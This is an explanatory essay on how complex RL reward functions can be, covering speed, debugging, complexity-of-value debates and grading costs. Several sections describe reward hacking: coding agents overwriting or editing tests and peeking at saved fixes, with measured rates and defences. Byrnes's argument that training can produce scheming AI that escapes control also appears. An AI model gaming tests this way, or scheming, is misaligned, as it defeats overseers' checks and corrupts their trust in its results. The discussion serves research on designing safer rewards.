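# How complex a reward function can be: running speed, programmer understanding and debugging

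## What a reward function is and where it runs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system tries something, a program gives the result a numerical score, and training makes the system more likely to repeat whatever scored high. The rule that computes this score is the reward function. Nobody shows the system a correct answer at this stage, so its programmers can convey what they want only through the score.

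For a long time the method was used mostly for games and robots. The current wave of its use in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, began with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on maths and coding problems whose answers a program could check. This account comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

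A reward function may be a single line or a large program. A short one leaves out most of what its programmers care about, but a long one runs more slowly, is harder to read and has more places where a mistake can occur. In practice, these problems limit how much anyone can specify in a reward function.

### One turn of the training cycle

The cycle starts with the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions and that training changes. The policy takes in a description of the current situation and outputs an action, such as motor commands for a robot, or a stretch of text or a computer command for a language model. The environment then responds to the action. For example, a simulator works out where the robot's legs have moved, or a computer runs the command and sends back its output. Next, the reward code runs and returns a number. Finally, a calculation called the update shifts the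 policy's internal parameters so that actions followed by high numbers become more probable and actions followed by low numbers become less probable.

"Reward code" here means the whole program that computes the reward, including any tests, scripts and other models it calls. "Environment" means the task, the real or simulated surroundings and the reward code together. Industry usage is looser, and Barber and Denain count the scoring program as part of the task. *RLVE* (2025), a paper on training language models with generated problems, defines an environment as a template for the instructions, a generator of problems and a verifier, which is the reward function. In one of its environments, the model has to sort a list. The generator makes the lists, which are longer at higher difficulty, and the verifier scores the answer. The Sudoku verifier checks the finished grid against the puzzle's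 rules rather than a stored solution, because a puzzle may have more than one solution.

In one common method, the policy attempts the same task several times, and the update favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and training pushes the policy towards the first and the last. If all four score 0, or all four score 1, the policy learns nothing. This is why several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want tasks that the current model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

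One complete attempt at a task is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Many systems discount later rewards when they add up the total:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its value. Discounting favours policies that earn rewards sooner. It also keeps the total finite on tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

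Many systems also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead from a given situation, because waiting until the end of an episode is a slow way to learn which moves were good. A chess program might receive its only reward when it wins, while its value function rates every position along the way. The first practical pitfall listed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) is confusing reward with value. Programmers write the reward function, but the system learns the value function from past rewards, and its estimates can be badly wrong in new situations.

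The update receives only the number, so an attempt that scored 1 by cheating strengthens the habits behind it just as much as an attempt that scored 1 by honest work. Scoring well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want is called reward hacking. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of a reward function that rewards code for passing its unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour), where the policy overwrites the tests with a line that always returns "True". Some definitions are broader. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, also counts getting the answer through a channel that was supposed to stay hidden, such as a copy of the official fix.

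### The same slot in three settings

Every system of this kind has a reward function, but the function and how often it runs differ considerably between systems.

When a simulated robot is learning to walk, for example, the reward code runs at every step, so an episode of 1,000 steps calls it 1,000 times. The simulator already holds the robot's speed, joint angles and height as exact numbers, so the function can be a line of arithmetic that takes forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for jerky movement and a larger one for falling over.

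A language model usually writes an answer or works through a task, perhaps over many thousands of words, and a grader then gives the finished attempt a single score. Anthropic's engineering guidance on testing AI agents defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of performance, and one task may have several graders.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) published the software for a whole training run of this type on 512 graphics processors. One program generates attempts with the current policy, another computes the updates, and a third passes work between them and calls the environments. Each reward function receives the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and a record of the attempt, and returns one number. If a task has several reward functions, the software combines their numbers using weights the programmers set. For coding problems, the reward code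 runs the model's program on up to 15 test cases, with more than 4,000 isolated test machines working at once. For maths, a rule-based checker compares the final answers. It rejected too many correct answers, so a second language model re-examines every answer the checker marks wrong.

The third setting, brain-like AGI, does not exist yet. The term is Byrnes's, for a possible artificial general intelligence (an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) that learns by algorithms similar to the brain's. In people, on Byrnes's account, evolution supplied the reward function as innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. In a brain-like AGI, the programmers would have to supply it, and Byrnes (2026), in *The technical alignment problem*, expects them to write it themselves as source code.

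The value function has a larger role in this design than in the other two, because it judges plans before the system carries them out, and the reward function corrects it only afterwards. Byrnes illustrates how the two can disagree with people who refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Taking the drug would trigger the brain's reward, but the learned value function rates the plan as bad, so they don't take it. Such a disagreement is dangerous when the plan is something like editing the reward function, because the correction would come too late.

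Byrnes also holds that language models depend far less on their reward functions, because most of their ability comes from imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AGI's motivations would start out random. The strength of this contrast depends on RL's share of training, and labs have been increasing the computing power they spend on RL.

### A reward function in ten lines

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, has to fix a bug in an existing program. Its designers want the bug gone, do not want to wait all day, and do not want the agent to touch certain files, the tests above all. A reward function for this might read:

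```
 1  function reward(attempt, task):
 2      forbidden = count_changed(attempt.files, task.protected_files)
 3      restore(attempt.files, task.protected_files)
 4      results   = run_tests(attempt.files, task.tests, limit_seconds = 300)
 5      passed    = results.passed / task.number_of_tests
 6      time_used = attempt.minutes / task.minutes_allowed
 7      score     = passed
 8      score     = score - 0.2 * time_used
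 9      score     = score - 0.5 * forbidden
10      return score
```

Line 2 counts the protected files that the agent changed, and line 3 restores the originals so an altered test cannot raise the score. Lines 4 and 5 run the tests and calculate the fraction that pass. The remaining lines subtract up to 0.2 for time and 0.5 for each forbidden edit. For example, the agent might get a task with 20 tests, 12 of which pass before it starts, and a limit of 30 minutes.

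| Attempt | Tests passed | Minutes | Forbidden edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, honest fix | 20 | 6 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Same fix, plus an edit to a test file | 20 | 6 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Slow, partial fix | 15 | 30 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Gives up at once | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The first two rows come out as the designers would want, but the last two don't, because an agent that gives up immediately outscores one that worked for half an hour and fixed three of the eight failing tests. Each line is reasonable on its own, but lines 5 and 8 together cause the problem.

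Published reward functions combine the same ingredients in different ways. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which trains teams of models, rewards the fraction of tests passed, as line 5 does. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, with separate penalties for long responses and for errors in using tools. All-or-nothing scoring alone would not fix the example, because the slow attempt would then score −0.2 and the idle one 0. Applying the time penalty only to successful attempts would fix it. *ExecCritic* (2026) does something similar by penalizing successful attempts that ran longer than they needed to, and a separate limit stops any attempt at 900 seconds.

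The lines about forbidden edits address a problem that developers have measured. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that, before its defences were in place, coding agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and looked through the project's saved history, which may contain the real fix, in 4.6% to 20.5%. Its defences include withholding the tests until grading and reversing any edits to them. However, restoring files protects only those on the list of files to restore. *FrogNano* points out that an edit to a test file can change the score only if the grader does not overwrite that file.

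The ten lines also don't handle crashes of the test machine, which working systems need to do. If the machine crashes, line 5 will probably return 0, and training will penalize an attempt that may have been good. Ruan and colleagues leave such attempts unscored, and Senghaas and colleagues exclude them from the update.

### Why the slot takes code

The designers can state their intention in one English sentence: "Fix the bug promptly and leave the tests alone." But the update needs a number for every attempt, and a training run produces far more attempts than people could mark by hand. So somebody has to decide beforehand what "promptly" means in minutes, which files count as tests, and how many failed tests are as bad as one forbidden edit. Line 9 makes one forbidden edit as bad as failing ten of the 20 tests, whether or not its programmer thought about it. For a brain-like AGI, the intention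 might take a whole book of ethics to state, and it would be much harder to work out what the code would have to contain.

Code can, however, send the attempt to a model that reads English. This might be a judge model, which is a language model that scores work against written instructions, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict the scores people would give. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes using both rules and a judge. The rules check the tests and penalise things like garbled text and malformed commands. The judge looks for faults that depend on context, such as skipping the relevant tests after a fix. In such a system, code still selects what the judge reads, turns its reply into a number, weights that number against the other scores and handles replies that make no sense.

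### Three limits

The first limit on a reward function's complexity is running time. Each policy update has to either wait for the scores or use attempts from an older version of the policy. Line 4 alone may take five minutes, so scoring 1,000 attempts could take more than 80 hours of machine time, and every further check adds more.

Programmers also have to be able to understand and check their code. It took a table of worked cases to find that the ten-line example rewards giving up. The KwaiKAT team's rules include one score for the task, six kinds of penalty and two kinds of partial credit for failed attempts, before the judge adds anything. The team used a judge partly because a full set of hand-written rules would have been too complex and penalised legitimate exploration.

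The third limit is the damage that an unnoticed fault can do. Changing the second minus sign in the example, on line 9, to a plus gives the agent that edits a test file a score of 1.46, compared with 0.96 for the honest agent. The program still runs and returns a number. The KwaiKAT team had a fault with a similar effect in practice. Errors in their own software corrupted the test results on roughly 6% to 7% of samples, in effect reversing the reward. Training kept crashing or improving slowly. The team at first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it before they traced much of the trouble to the environment.

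## How much a reward function has to say

A reward function might need ten lines or ten million, depending on what it has to specify. If ten lines were always enough, running time, readability and debugging would rarely limit anyone. People who disagree about how long a reward function must be are often measuring complexity in different ways.

### Ways to measure complexity

Lines of code are the easiest thing to count, but a single line may call something much larger. For example, one line of the coding agent's reward function runs the tests, which could be thousands of lines long.

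A function's description length is the length of the shortest program that computes it, including everything the program calls. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity. A table of the squares of the first thousand whole numbers has a tiny description length, because a single line of code that multiplies a number by itself can replace it. A table of a thousand random numbers can't be shortened this way. No general procedure finds the shortest program for every function, so people use description length more in arguments than in practice.

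Programmers may care more about the number of weighted terms, the separate scores that a function adds together. The coding example has terms for tests, time and forbidden edits. Any two terms can interact badly, as tests and time did when they rewarded giving up. A function with n terms has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three terms and 45 for ten.

A reward function's complexity also depends on its inputs. A robot's speed can be read directly from the simulator, but a function that penalises the robot for frightening a bystander needs a way to detect fear, which may be much harder to build than the rest of the function.

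None of these measures determines running time. For example, a function that rates a chess position by trying every possible sequence of ten moves needs only about ten lines of code. With 30 legal moves at each turn, it has to examine 30¹⁰ (about 590 trillion) positions, which takes almost 19 years at a million positions per second.

| Reward function | Lines | Description length | Time per call |
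|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for winning at chess, −1 for losing, 0 for a draw | About 3 | Short | Microseconds |
| Search of every ten-move sequence | About 10 | Short | 19 years |
| Table of a million arbitrary scores | 1,000,000 | Long | Microseconds |
| Call to a judge model | 1 | Very long, because it includes the model | Seconds |

### The case for a long specification

The best-known argument that a reward function would need a long description comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies but can't take instructions in English. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user tells the device to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The device makes the gas main explode, which hurls her body into the air. If the user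 adds a rule against blowing the building apart, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new rule blocks one bad outcome but leaves others, because the user also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else that the rules leave out. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

Arbital's *Complexity of value* states the thesis more formally, for an AI whose goals have to be complete from the start, with no further information from people. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. According to the thesis, nobody could encode that list in one page of Python code. The items also don't reduce to one another. An AI that wanted only happiness might give people a little more freedom if that were its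 only option, but a very powerful one would produce more happiness by making huge numbers of brains and setting them all to maximum happiness.

The thesis rests on three claims. Intrinsic complexity means that what people value consists of many independent facts. Incompressibility means that no simple principle generates those facts. Fragility means that a specification missing a small part can lose nearly all of the value. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve 0% of the value rather than 95%, for instance if the missing part was the requirement that somebody conscious be there to enjoy the good life the AI creates.

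The support for incompressibility is a counting argument. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes, but only about 256⁹⁹⁰ programs of 990 bytes or fewer, so at most about one string in 10²⁴ can be shortened by even ten bytes. (Arbital gives a much looser bound of one in 1,024.) However, this applies to random strings, and human values are not random. Neither is English prose, which ordinary software compresses to less than half its size. The argument is a reason to doubt any particular simple theory of value, but it doesn't show how long the full specification is. Arbital concedes that no single demonstration rules out every simple proposal.

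The argument for fragility rests on a thought experiment, not a measurement, and how much fragility matters depends on how strongly the AI optimizes its reward. The ten-line coding function leaves out almost everything people care about, but this does little harm when the agent is weak and runs in a closed test machine.

Giving an AI only modest tasks may not avoid the problem. According to a reply in the discussion on Arbital, modest tasks can need a lot of specification too. An AI told to paint all the cars pink should not fill the galaxy with pink cars, and ruling out every such outcome is much harder than describing the paint job.

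In a 2024 note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky says that the essay was about what an AI would have to want, and that he never claimed in it that a superintelligent AI would fail to understand people. He was answering people who took the fluency with which today's language models describe human values as a refutation of his argument. With these models, programmers can replace some of the specification with a call to a learned judge, but this creates other problems.

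### Short functions and complicated wants

A short reward function can produce very complicated preferences. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose reward for chess is in the first row of the table. Byrnes estimates that, after training, its value function uses millions of bits of information to evaluate board positions.

Byrnes thinks people are similar. He guesses that the human innate reward function would take dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), while an adult's preferences contain at least millions of bits. Two hundred lines of 40 characters come to 64,000 bits, so on these figures less than a tenth of the information in an adult's preferences could come from the reward function. The rest has to come from somewhere else. If K stands for description length, then, up to a small constant:

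K(preferences) ≤ K(reward function) + K(learning algorithm) + K(experience)

For a person, the last term is enormous because it includes a childhood among other people. AlphaZero's experience came from playing against itself, so a short program could in principle reproduce all of its judgements by repeating the training with the same random numbers. Its preferences look complicated mainly because they took so much computation to produce.

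Byrnes's short reward function only partly answers Yudkowsky, because it depends on learning from people, which the complexity-of-value thesis excludes. Both could be right if a short reward function and years of experience together produce a long list of wants.

Some people find the same estimate more hopeful. They argue that if evolution produced a short function that makes people reasonably kind, plenty of other short functions would probably work too, so programmers wouldn't have to be very precise. Byrnes disagrees, because changing a short function can change everything learned from it. For example, flipping the sign of AlphaZero's reward would make it try to lose.

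Byrnes also points to high-functioning sociopaths in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of an introduction to brain-like AGI. They can understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it but are not motivated by it, which Byrnes attributes to differences in their innate social drives. If that is right, a fairly small change to the human reward function is enough to remove the part that matters most for safety. But innate drives presumably vary somewhat from person to person, and most people still turn out recognisably moral, so the function must tolerate some variation. How much can't be tested, because nobody has written the function down.

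### What evolution may have written

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and formerly worked on neuroscience at DeepMind, thinks AI researchers have neglected this part of the brain. They tend to choose mathematically simple training signals, such as how well a model predicts the next word. Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), that evolution may have put much of its complexity into many separate signals, which train different brain areas at different stages of development.

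Short reward rules could help to explain how so little genetic information builds a brain. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes by Patel's figure, and only a small fraction of it concerns the brain. Patel suggested that each reward rule might be equivalent to one line of Python, so even a thousand of them (an illustrative number) would take up little space. Marblestone agreed.

The idea builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the rewards. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone cites a 2023 mouse study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected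 if those regions contain many special-purpose circuits, because nerve cells that have to connect correctly without learning probably need distinctive chemical markers to find one another. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send training signals to different compartments of a learning centre.

Cell types are only an indirect measure of the reward function's complexity, though. The steering subsystem also controls vomiting, goosebumps, hormones and reflexes, and circuits for these would add cell types without making the reward function more complex. Marblestone says Byrnes's theory is far from validated in its details and thinks testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

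The size of the human reward function also depends on what one includes. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem sends perhaps hundreds to thousands of different training signals, including the main reward. A few hundred lines might describe that reward, while the full set of signals could take many more.

Marblestone and Byrnes also differ on what the complexity is for. Marblestone thinks elaborate training signals may be a large part of why people learn so much from so little data. Byrnes told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, that a reward function good enough for a capable AGI would need curiosity and a few other ingredients, but would not be very hard to write. On this view, the difficult part is making the AGI safe, and a developer could leave that part out and still have an impressive product.

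### What extra lines cannot supply

Programmers cannot code some of what they want to specify, however long the code is, because no variable in the program represents it. Byrnes compares the genome to business software, which is full of specific rules such as "if the customer is in Texas, attach this form." This rule works because the program already has a variable for the customer's state. The equivalent in a mouse is a circuit that makes it run when a dark shape grows in the upper part of its view, which often means a bird is diving at it.

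That circuit cannot use the mouse's visual cortex. The cortex learns to see from scratch, so it is impossible to predict which of its neurons, if any, will respond to expanding dark shapes. Byrnes argues that this is why the steering subsystem has its own simple visual system. These fixed detectors can pick out a looming shape or a face, but not debt, popularity or soy sauce.

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have the same problem. They might want to write a line such as "if the plan is dishonest, subtract 10", but when they write it, the system has no concept of honesty. After training it may have one, stored among billions of unlabelled numbers. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes considers waiting until the system has learned the relevant concepts before installing the right motivations. By then, however, the system may be capable enough to interfere.

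An alternative is to reward behaviour that programmers can observe. *Reward Function Design* uses the term "behaviorist" for such reward functions, which depend only on outward actions and the state of the world. It classes almost every reward function in the research literature as this kind. Byrnes objects that a penalty for lying then becomes a penalty for being caught lying.

Adding more lines to the reward code does not remove this problem. Suppose a successful lie raises an agent's score by 2, and the code subtracts 10 for every lie it detects. If it detects a fraction p of lies, a lie changes the score by 2 − 10p on average, so lying raises the average score whenever the code catches fewer than 20% of lies. Now suppose the programmers add checks that catch 90% of the lies they know about. Those lies now lower the score by 7 points on average. But any kind of lie that the checks catch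 less than 20% of the time still raises the average score, so training strengthens it.

Byrnes expects this to end in scheming, where an AI acts cooperatively while looking for chances to escape control. He extends the argument to language models whose abilities come overwhelmingly from RL. The argument is a prediction about where training leads, not an experimental result. It depends on the system meeting enough undetected opportunities during training to learn a general lesson from them.

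### Rewards that read internal states

As a remedy, Byrnes proposes a reward function that takes some of the system's own thoughts as input. He uses fear of spiders to illustrate how the brain might do this. A fixed detector can trigger a negative reward when a large spider is in view, but not when someone has good reason to believe that an unseen spider is nearby. If the brain relied on this detector alone, people could make themselves feel better by closing their eyes.

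In Byrnes's account, the brain gets around this with learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. When something small and dark rushes towards a person, the fixed circuit makes them flinch. A predictor receives signals from the learning subsystem and learns to predict the flinch. Over time it strengthens its connections to the neurons that improve its predictions, including those that represent spiders. When a friend later says "there's a spider on your back", those neurons become active and the predictor responds. The reward function uses the predictor's output to issue a negative reward, although the fixed circuit has detected nothing.

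A short piece of fixed code can respond to a concept that nobody could have named in advance. The code needs only a crude detector, a predictor trained on the detector's output, and a rule that uses the prediction.

The same mechanism might help discourage lying. Byrnes thinks that people get a small reward whenever they imagine others approving of them, even if nobody is watching, and he treats pride as one result. Someone with this drive can feel bad about a lie that no one will discover. If an AGI had an equivalent, its reward for honesty would depend less on whether an outside check caught its lies.

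However, a reward function that reads internal states creates a new way to cheat, because the system could change its thoughts instead of the situation. *Reward Is Not Enough* describes a camper, Ned, who wakes to see a huge spider running at him. Suppose Ned's brain then adjusts every connection to make such bad experiences less likely. He becomes less keen on camping, as intended, but he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. The parts of the system that form beliefs therefore have to learn from the accuracy of their predictions, not from reward.

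The remedy also relies on learned components, although Byrnes rejects reward models trained on human ratings because he expects a powerful optimiser to exploit their errors. He told Shapira that he is most optimistic about reward functions that are "more or less legible Python code". A hand-written function that uses learned predictors is easier to read than a fully learned one, but the predictors can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes says he does not yet have a workable plan. His main evidence that one exists is that human social drives produce people who are kind at least sometimes.

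### Why programmers would write it by hand

The human reward function evolved by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes doubts that AI developers could copy this method, because testing each candidate would mean training a whole AGI with it. By an estimate he uses, evolution took about as much computation as a quadrillion training runs of GPT-5. He therefore expects developers to write the reward function by hand and use automatic search to set only a few numbers in it, such as the weights on the terms.

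The number of training runs required is a reason to keep the search small. Trying five values for each of four weights takes 5⁴ = 625 runs, while ten weights would take almost 10 million. Cleverer searches need fewer runs, and runs take little compute for a small robot in a simulator, but searching over whole programs is probably still impractical when each test is a full-scale training run.

A search is also limited to the reward functions among its candidates. Byrnes expects that if researchers set up a search today, every candidate would produce an AI with no concern for people. The search would also need a way to score the resulting AIs, and a test that a scheming AI could pass would select for scheming.

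Writing a reward function by hand does not make it safe. Even 500 lines of Python would have unintended optima, meaning situations that score extremely well but that nobody wanted. Python has an exact meaning, so the programmers know what the machine will compute, but not which behaviour will maximise it. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes gives the example of rewarding an AI for increasing a bank balance, which would work for a while, until the AI became able to borrow money or hack the bank. People often raise a similar objection to defining rewards in English, which is that a powerful optimiser will find whichever interpretation of the words is easiest to satisfy.

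Nearly all possible 500-line programs would be bad reward functions, and so would nearly all possible sets of English instructions. Someone has to be able to pick out a good one, and extra length helps only if the programmers know which lines to add.

### Tasks that no standard reward can express

Even a programmer who knew exactly which behaviour to encourage might be unable to express it as a standard RL reward function. Such functions are Markovian, which means that they depend only on the current situation and action, not on how the system got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no Markovian reward function. The result holds for each of the three ways they considered to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths a system might take.

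A small example shows how this can happen. A robot moves back and forth between rooms A and B. In each room it presses a left or a right button, and either button sends it to the other room. Its designers want it to press the same button in both rooms, but don't care which. Write V(LR) for the return from pressing left in A and right in B, and so on. The return is the sum of what the robot earns in each room, so

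V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

because both sides contain the same four rewards. The designers need both policies on the left to score higher than both on the right, which would make the left-hand total larger. That contradicts the equation, so no choice of rewards works.

Adding terms or adjusting weights would not help, because the function lacks an input it needs. If it can also read which button the robot pressed last, one line that gives a reward of 1 when the two presses match is enough.

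Abel and colleagues also devised algorithms that check whether a suitable reward function exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does. Their running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, which is manageable for small, fully described environments. The algorithms don't help much in the real world, where nobody can list all the situations or state the task exactly.

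*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies tasks that are more common in practice, including those with several objectives and those where risk matters. For example, suppose one policy always earns 10 points, and another earns 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both average 10, so ordinary RL treats them as equally good, even if the designers strongly prefer the safe one. Scoring the square root of the total would fix this, since the safe policy would then get about 3.2 and the risky one about 2.2 on average. But the reward function would then have to depend on the total for the whole episode.

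These results constrain a robot's step-by-step reward more than a language model's grader, which usually reads the whole attempt before scoring it. They also don't show how often designers run into an inexpressible task, because Abel and colleagues give counterexamples rather than a general description of which tasks are inexpressible.

A single reward signal can also be unsuitable when different parts of a system need different incentives. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes gives the example of a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the notes should get more reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides how to spend the day should get more reward for practicing when the song sounds worse, because a bad singer needs more practice. Rewarding improvement instead would discourage a bad singer that was improving slowly, even though it needs practice most.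 In the evolved brain, the two parts receive separate signals. Byrnes suspects that a safe AGI would need something similar, with one reward for making plans and another, based only on clarity and honesty, for choosing what to tell people.

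## How running time limits the reward function

A reward function can be too slow to use for training even if it expresses exactly what its programmers want. The acceptable running time depends on how many scores each update needs, how many calls can run at once, and whether the rest of the system can do useful work while the scores are being computed.

### The cost of a round of scoring

Suppose a policy update needs N scores, one call to the reward code takes t seconds on average, and W workers share the calls. A worker might be a processor, a test machine or a human reviewer. If the work divides evenly, scoring takes

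T = N × t / W

It rarely divides evenly, because some calls take much longer than others and the batch is not complete until the slowest one ends. If each free worker takes the next waiting call, then

T ≤ N × t / W + t_max

where t_max is the length of the longest call. T also can't be shorter than t_max, however many workers there are. For example, 999 one-second calls and a single 60-second call add up to 1,059 seconds of work. With 100 workers that is less than 11 seconds each, but the batch still takes at least 60 seconds, and it would with 1,000 workers too.

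A few test runs take much longer than most. Across 3,699 attempts at coding tasks, *LEGO-RL* reports that the tests took a median of 4.1 seconds to run, but one run in a hundred took more than 15 minutes. A batch of 512 attempts would contain about five runs that slow.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, timed maths and code graders on 64 workers. Scoring 1,024 answers took 3.9 seconds for maths and 552.4 seconds for code. Each worker handled 16 answers, so a maths answer took about a quarter of a second and a program about 35 seconds. Programs took longer because each had to run on its whole set of test cases. In a mixed batch, the slowest program would have delayed the maths scores, so the team trained on maths first and code afterwards. Training on maths alone also improved the models' coding.

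### Three illustrative cases

These cases use made-up round numbers.

If a simulator for a walking robot produces 200,000 steps a second and the reward function takes 1 millisecond per step, a single processor needs 200 seconds to score each second of the simulator's output. To keep up, the programmers need 200 processors or a reward function that runs in 5 microseconds. A few lines of arithmetic can run that fast, but even a small language model takes longer than 5 microseconds per call.

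A coding run has 1,024 attempts per update, a test suite that takes 60 seconds, and 256 test machines. Each machine runs four suites, so scoring takes 4 minutes. If the model spends 10 minutes generating all the attempts before any tests start, scoring adds 40% to that time. If each suite starts as soon as its attempt is ready, most of the tests run while the model is still writing other attempts. The delay could then fall to about a minute, the time it takes to test the last attempt.

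In the third case, a person spends one minute reviewing each of 2 million episodes. That is about 33,000 hours, or 17 working years of 2,000 hours each.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained an early language model for 2 million episodes to continue text in a given style or to summarise articles. They used as few as 5,000 human labels for the style tasks (one for every 400 episodes) and up to 60,000 for the summaries (one for every 33). For each label, a person picked the best of four texts. At a minute each, 60,000 labels would take one person half a working year. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model, which then scored every episode.

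People could still hold up the run in some experiments, because the team kept collecting labels during training and the software paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Three quarters of the labels to be collected during training were due by the halfway point.

### When scoring can overlap with other work

If generation, scoring and the update run one after another and take G, S and U minutes, one cycle takes G + S + U. Asynchronous grading starts on each attempt as soon as it is ready, so scoring overlaps with generation and the cycle takes roughly

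max(G, S) + U

plus a short wait for the last scores. If G is 10 minutes, grading that takes 4 minutes nearly disappears, but grading that takes 15 minutes still lengthens the cycle by at least 5.

Grading adds almost no time to training in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which trains models to write programs that a proof checker can verify. The checker has up to 30 or 90 seconds for each program, depending on the programming language. With a 35-billion-parameter model, a training cycle takes about an hour. The model update takes just over half of that time, and generation takes about a third. The checks overlap with generation, so lowering the checker's time limit does not shorten the cycle. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), asynchronous grading cut the time for checking code from 1,172 to 416 seconds per batch of 1,024 attempts.

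Running the grader alongside generation hides less of the grading time when the grader is a slow judge model. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a training cycle took 313 seconds with simple rules as the reward and 563 seconds with a judge model that ran after generation. Running the judge alongside generation reduced this to 449 seconds. A faster judge reduced it to 337 seconds, 7.7% more than with rules. However, the judge had 16 graphics processors of its own, as many as the main training setup, so the extra time understates the extra computation.

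If the total hardware is fixed, reserving part of it for the judge can slow training. *StageBreaker* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the training of video generators, where the judge examines many frames and reasons at length about each video. Giving the judge its own processors and starting it early made training 20% to 29% slower than running the stages one after another. The judge's processors were idle for 64% of each cycle. The remaining processors had to do all the other work, then spent 13% of the cycle waiting for the last score.

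Their remedy relies on the update for each attempt being a product, A × g. Here g is the change to the policy's parameters that would make the attempt more likely, and A measures how far its score lies above or below the group's average. Only A depends on the score, so the system can calculate g while the judge is still running and multiply by A later. It has to keep two versions of g, because a cap on the size of updates works differently for good and bad attempts. Together with two other scheduling changes, calculating g early made training up to 1.41 times as fast as running the stages in turn, and the resulting updates were the same.

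In fully asynchronous training, the policy also generates new attempts while the system is still updating it on earlier ones. *Miles v0.1* (2026), software for this kind of training, requires separate processors for generation and updates. In a comparison by *LEGO-RL*, the asynchronous run completed seven updates in the time the synchronous run needed for three. After a correction for hardware differences, an update took about 1.0 hour in the asynchronous run and 1.9 hours in the synchronous one.

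The disadvantage is that the policy learns from attempts by an older version of itself. According to *ReFlow* (2026), a larger gap between the versions can waste data and destabilise training, while the gain in speed soon levels off. *LEGO-RL* allows a gap of one version.

### How much time grading takes

In published measurements, grading took from 4% to 64% of the time. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed three kinds of grader with the same 14-billion-parameter model. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared graders for coding agents, including a model that explores the program's files instead of running tests. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) trained models with rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time.

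| Measured by | Task and grader | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| *LEGO-RL* | Coding agent, tests | 3.9% of an average attempt |
| Gao and colleagues | Maths, rules | 5% of a cycle |
| Gao and colleagues | Open questions, small judge model | 7% of a cycle |
| Zeng and colleagues | Coding agent, model that explores the files | 7.2% of an average attempt |
| Gao and colleagues | Short programs, tests | 13% of a cycle |
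| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* | Open-ended prompts, judge model without overlap | 44% of a cycle |
| Yazdani and colleagues | Medical questions, rubric | 64% of a cycle |

The share of running time spent on scoring also depends on how long attempts take to generate. In the runs by Zeng and colleagues, coding agents spent an average of 2,308 seconds on each attempt, so even the slowest grader's 180 seconds made little difference. The reward function could have been much more elaborate, since tripling that grading time would have lengthened the average attempt by only about 14%.

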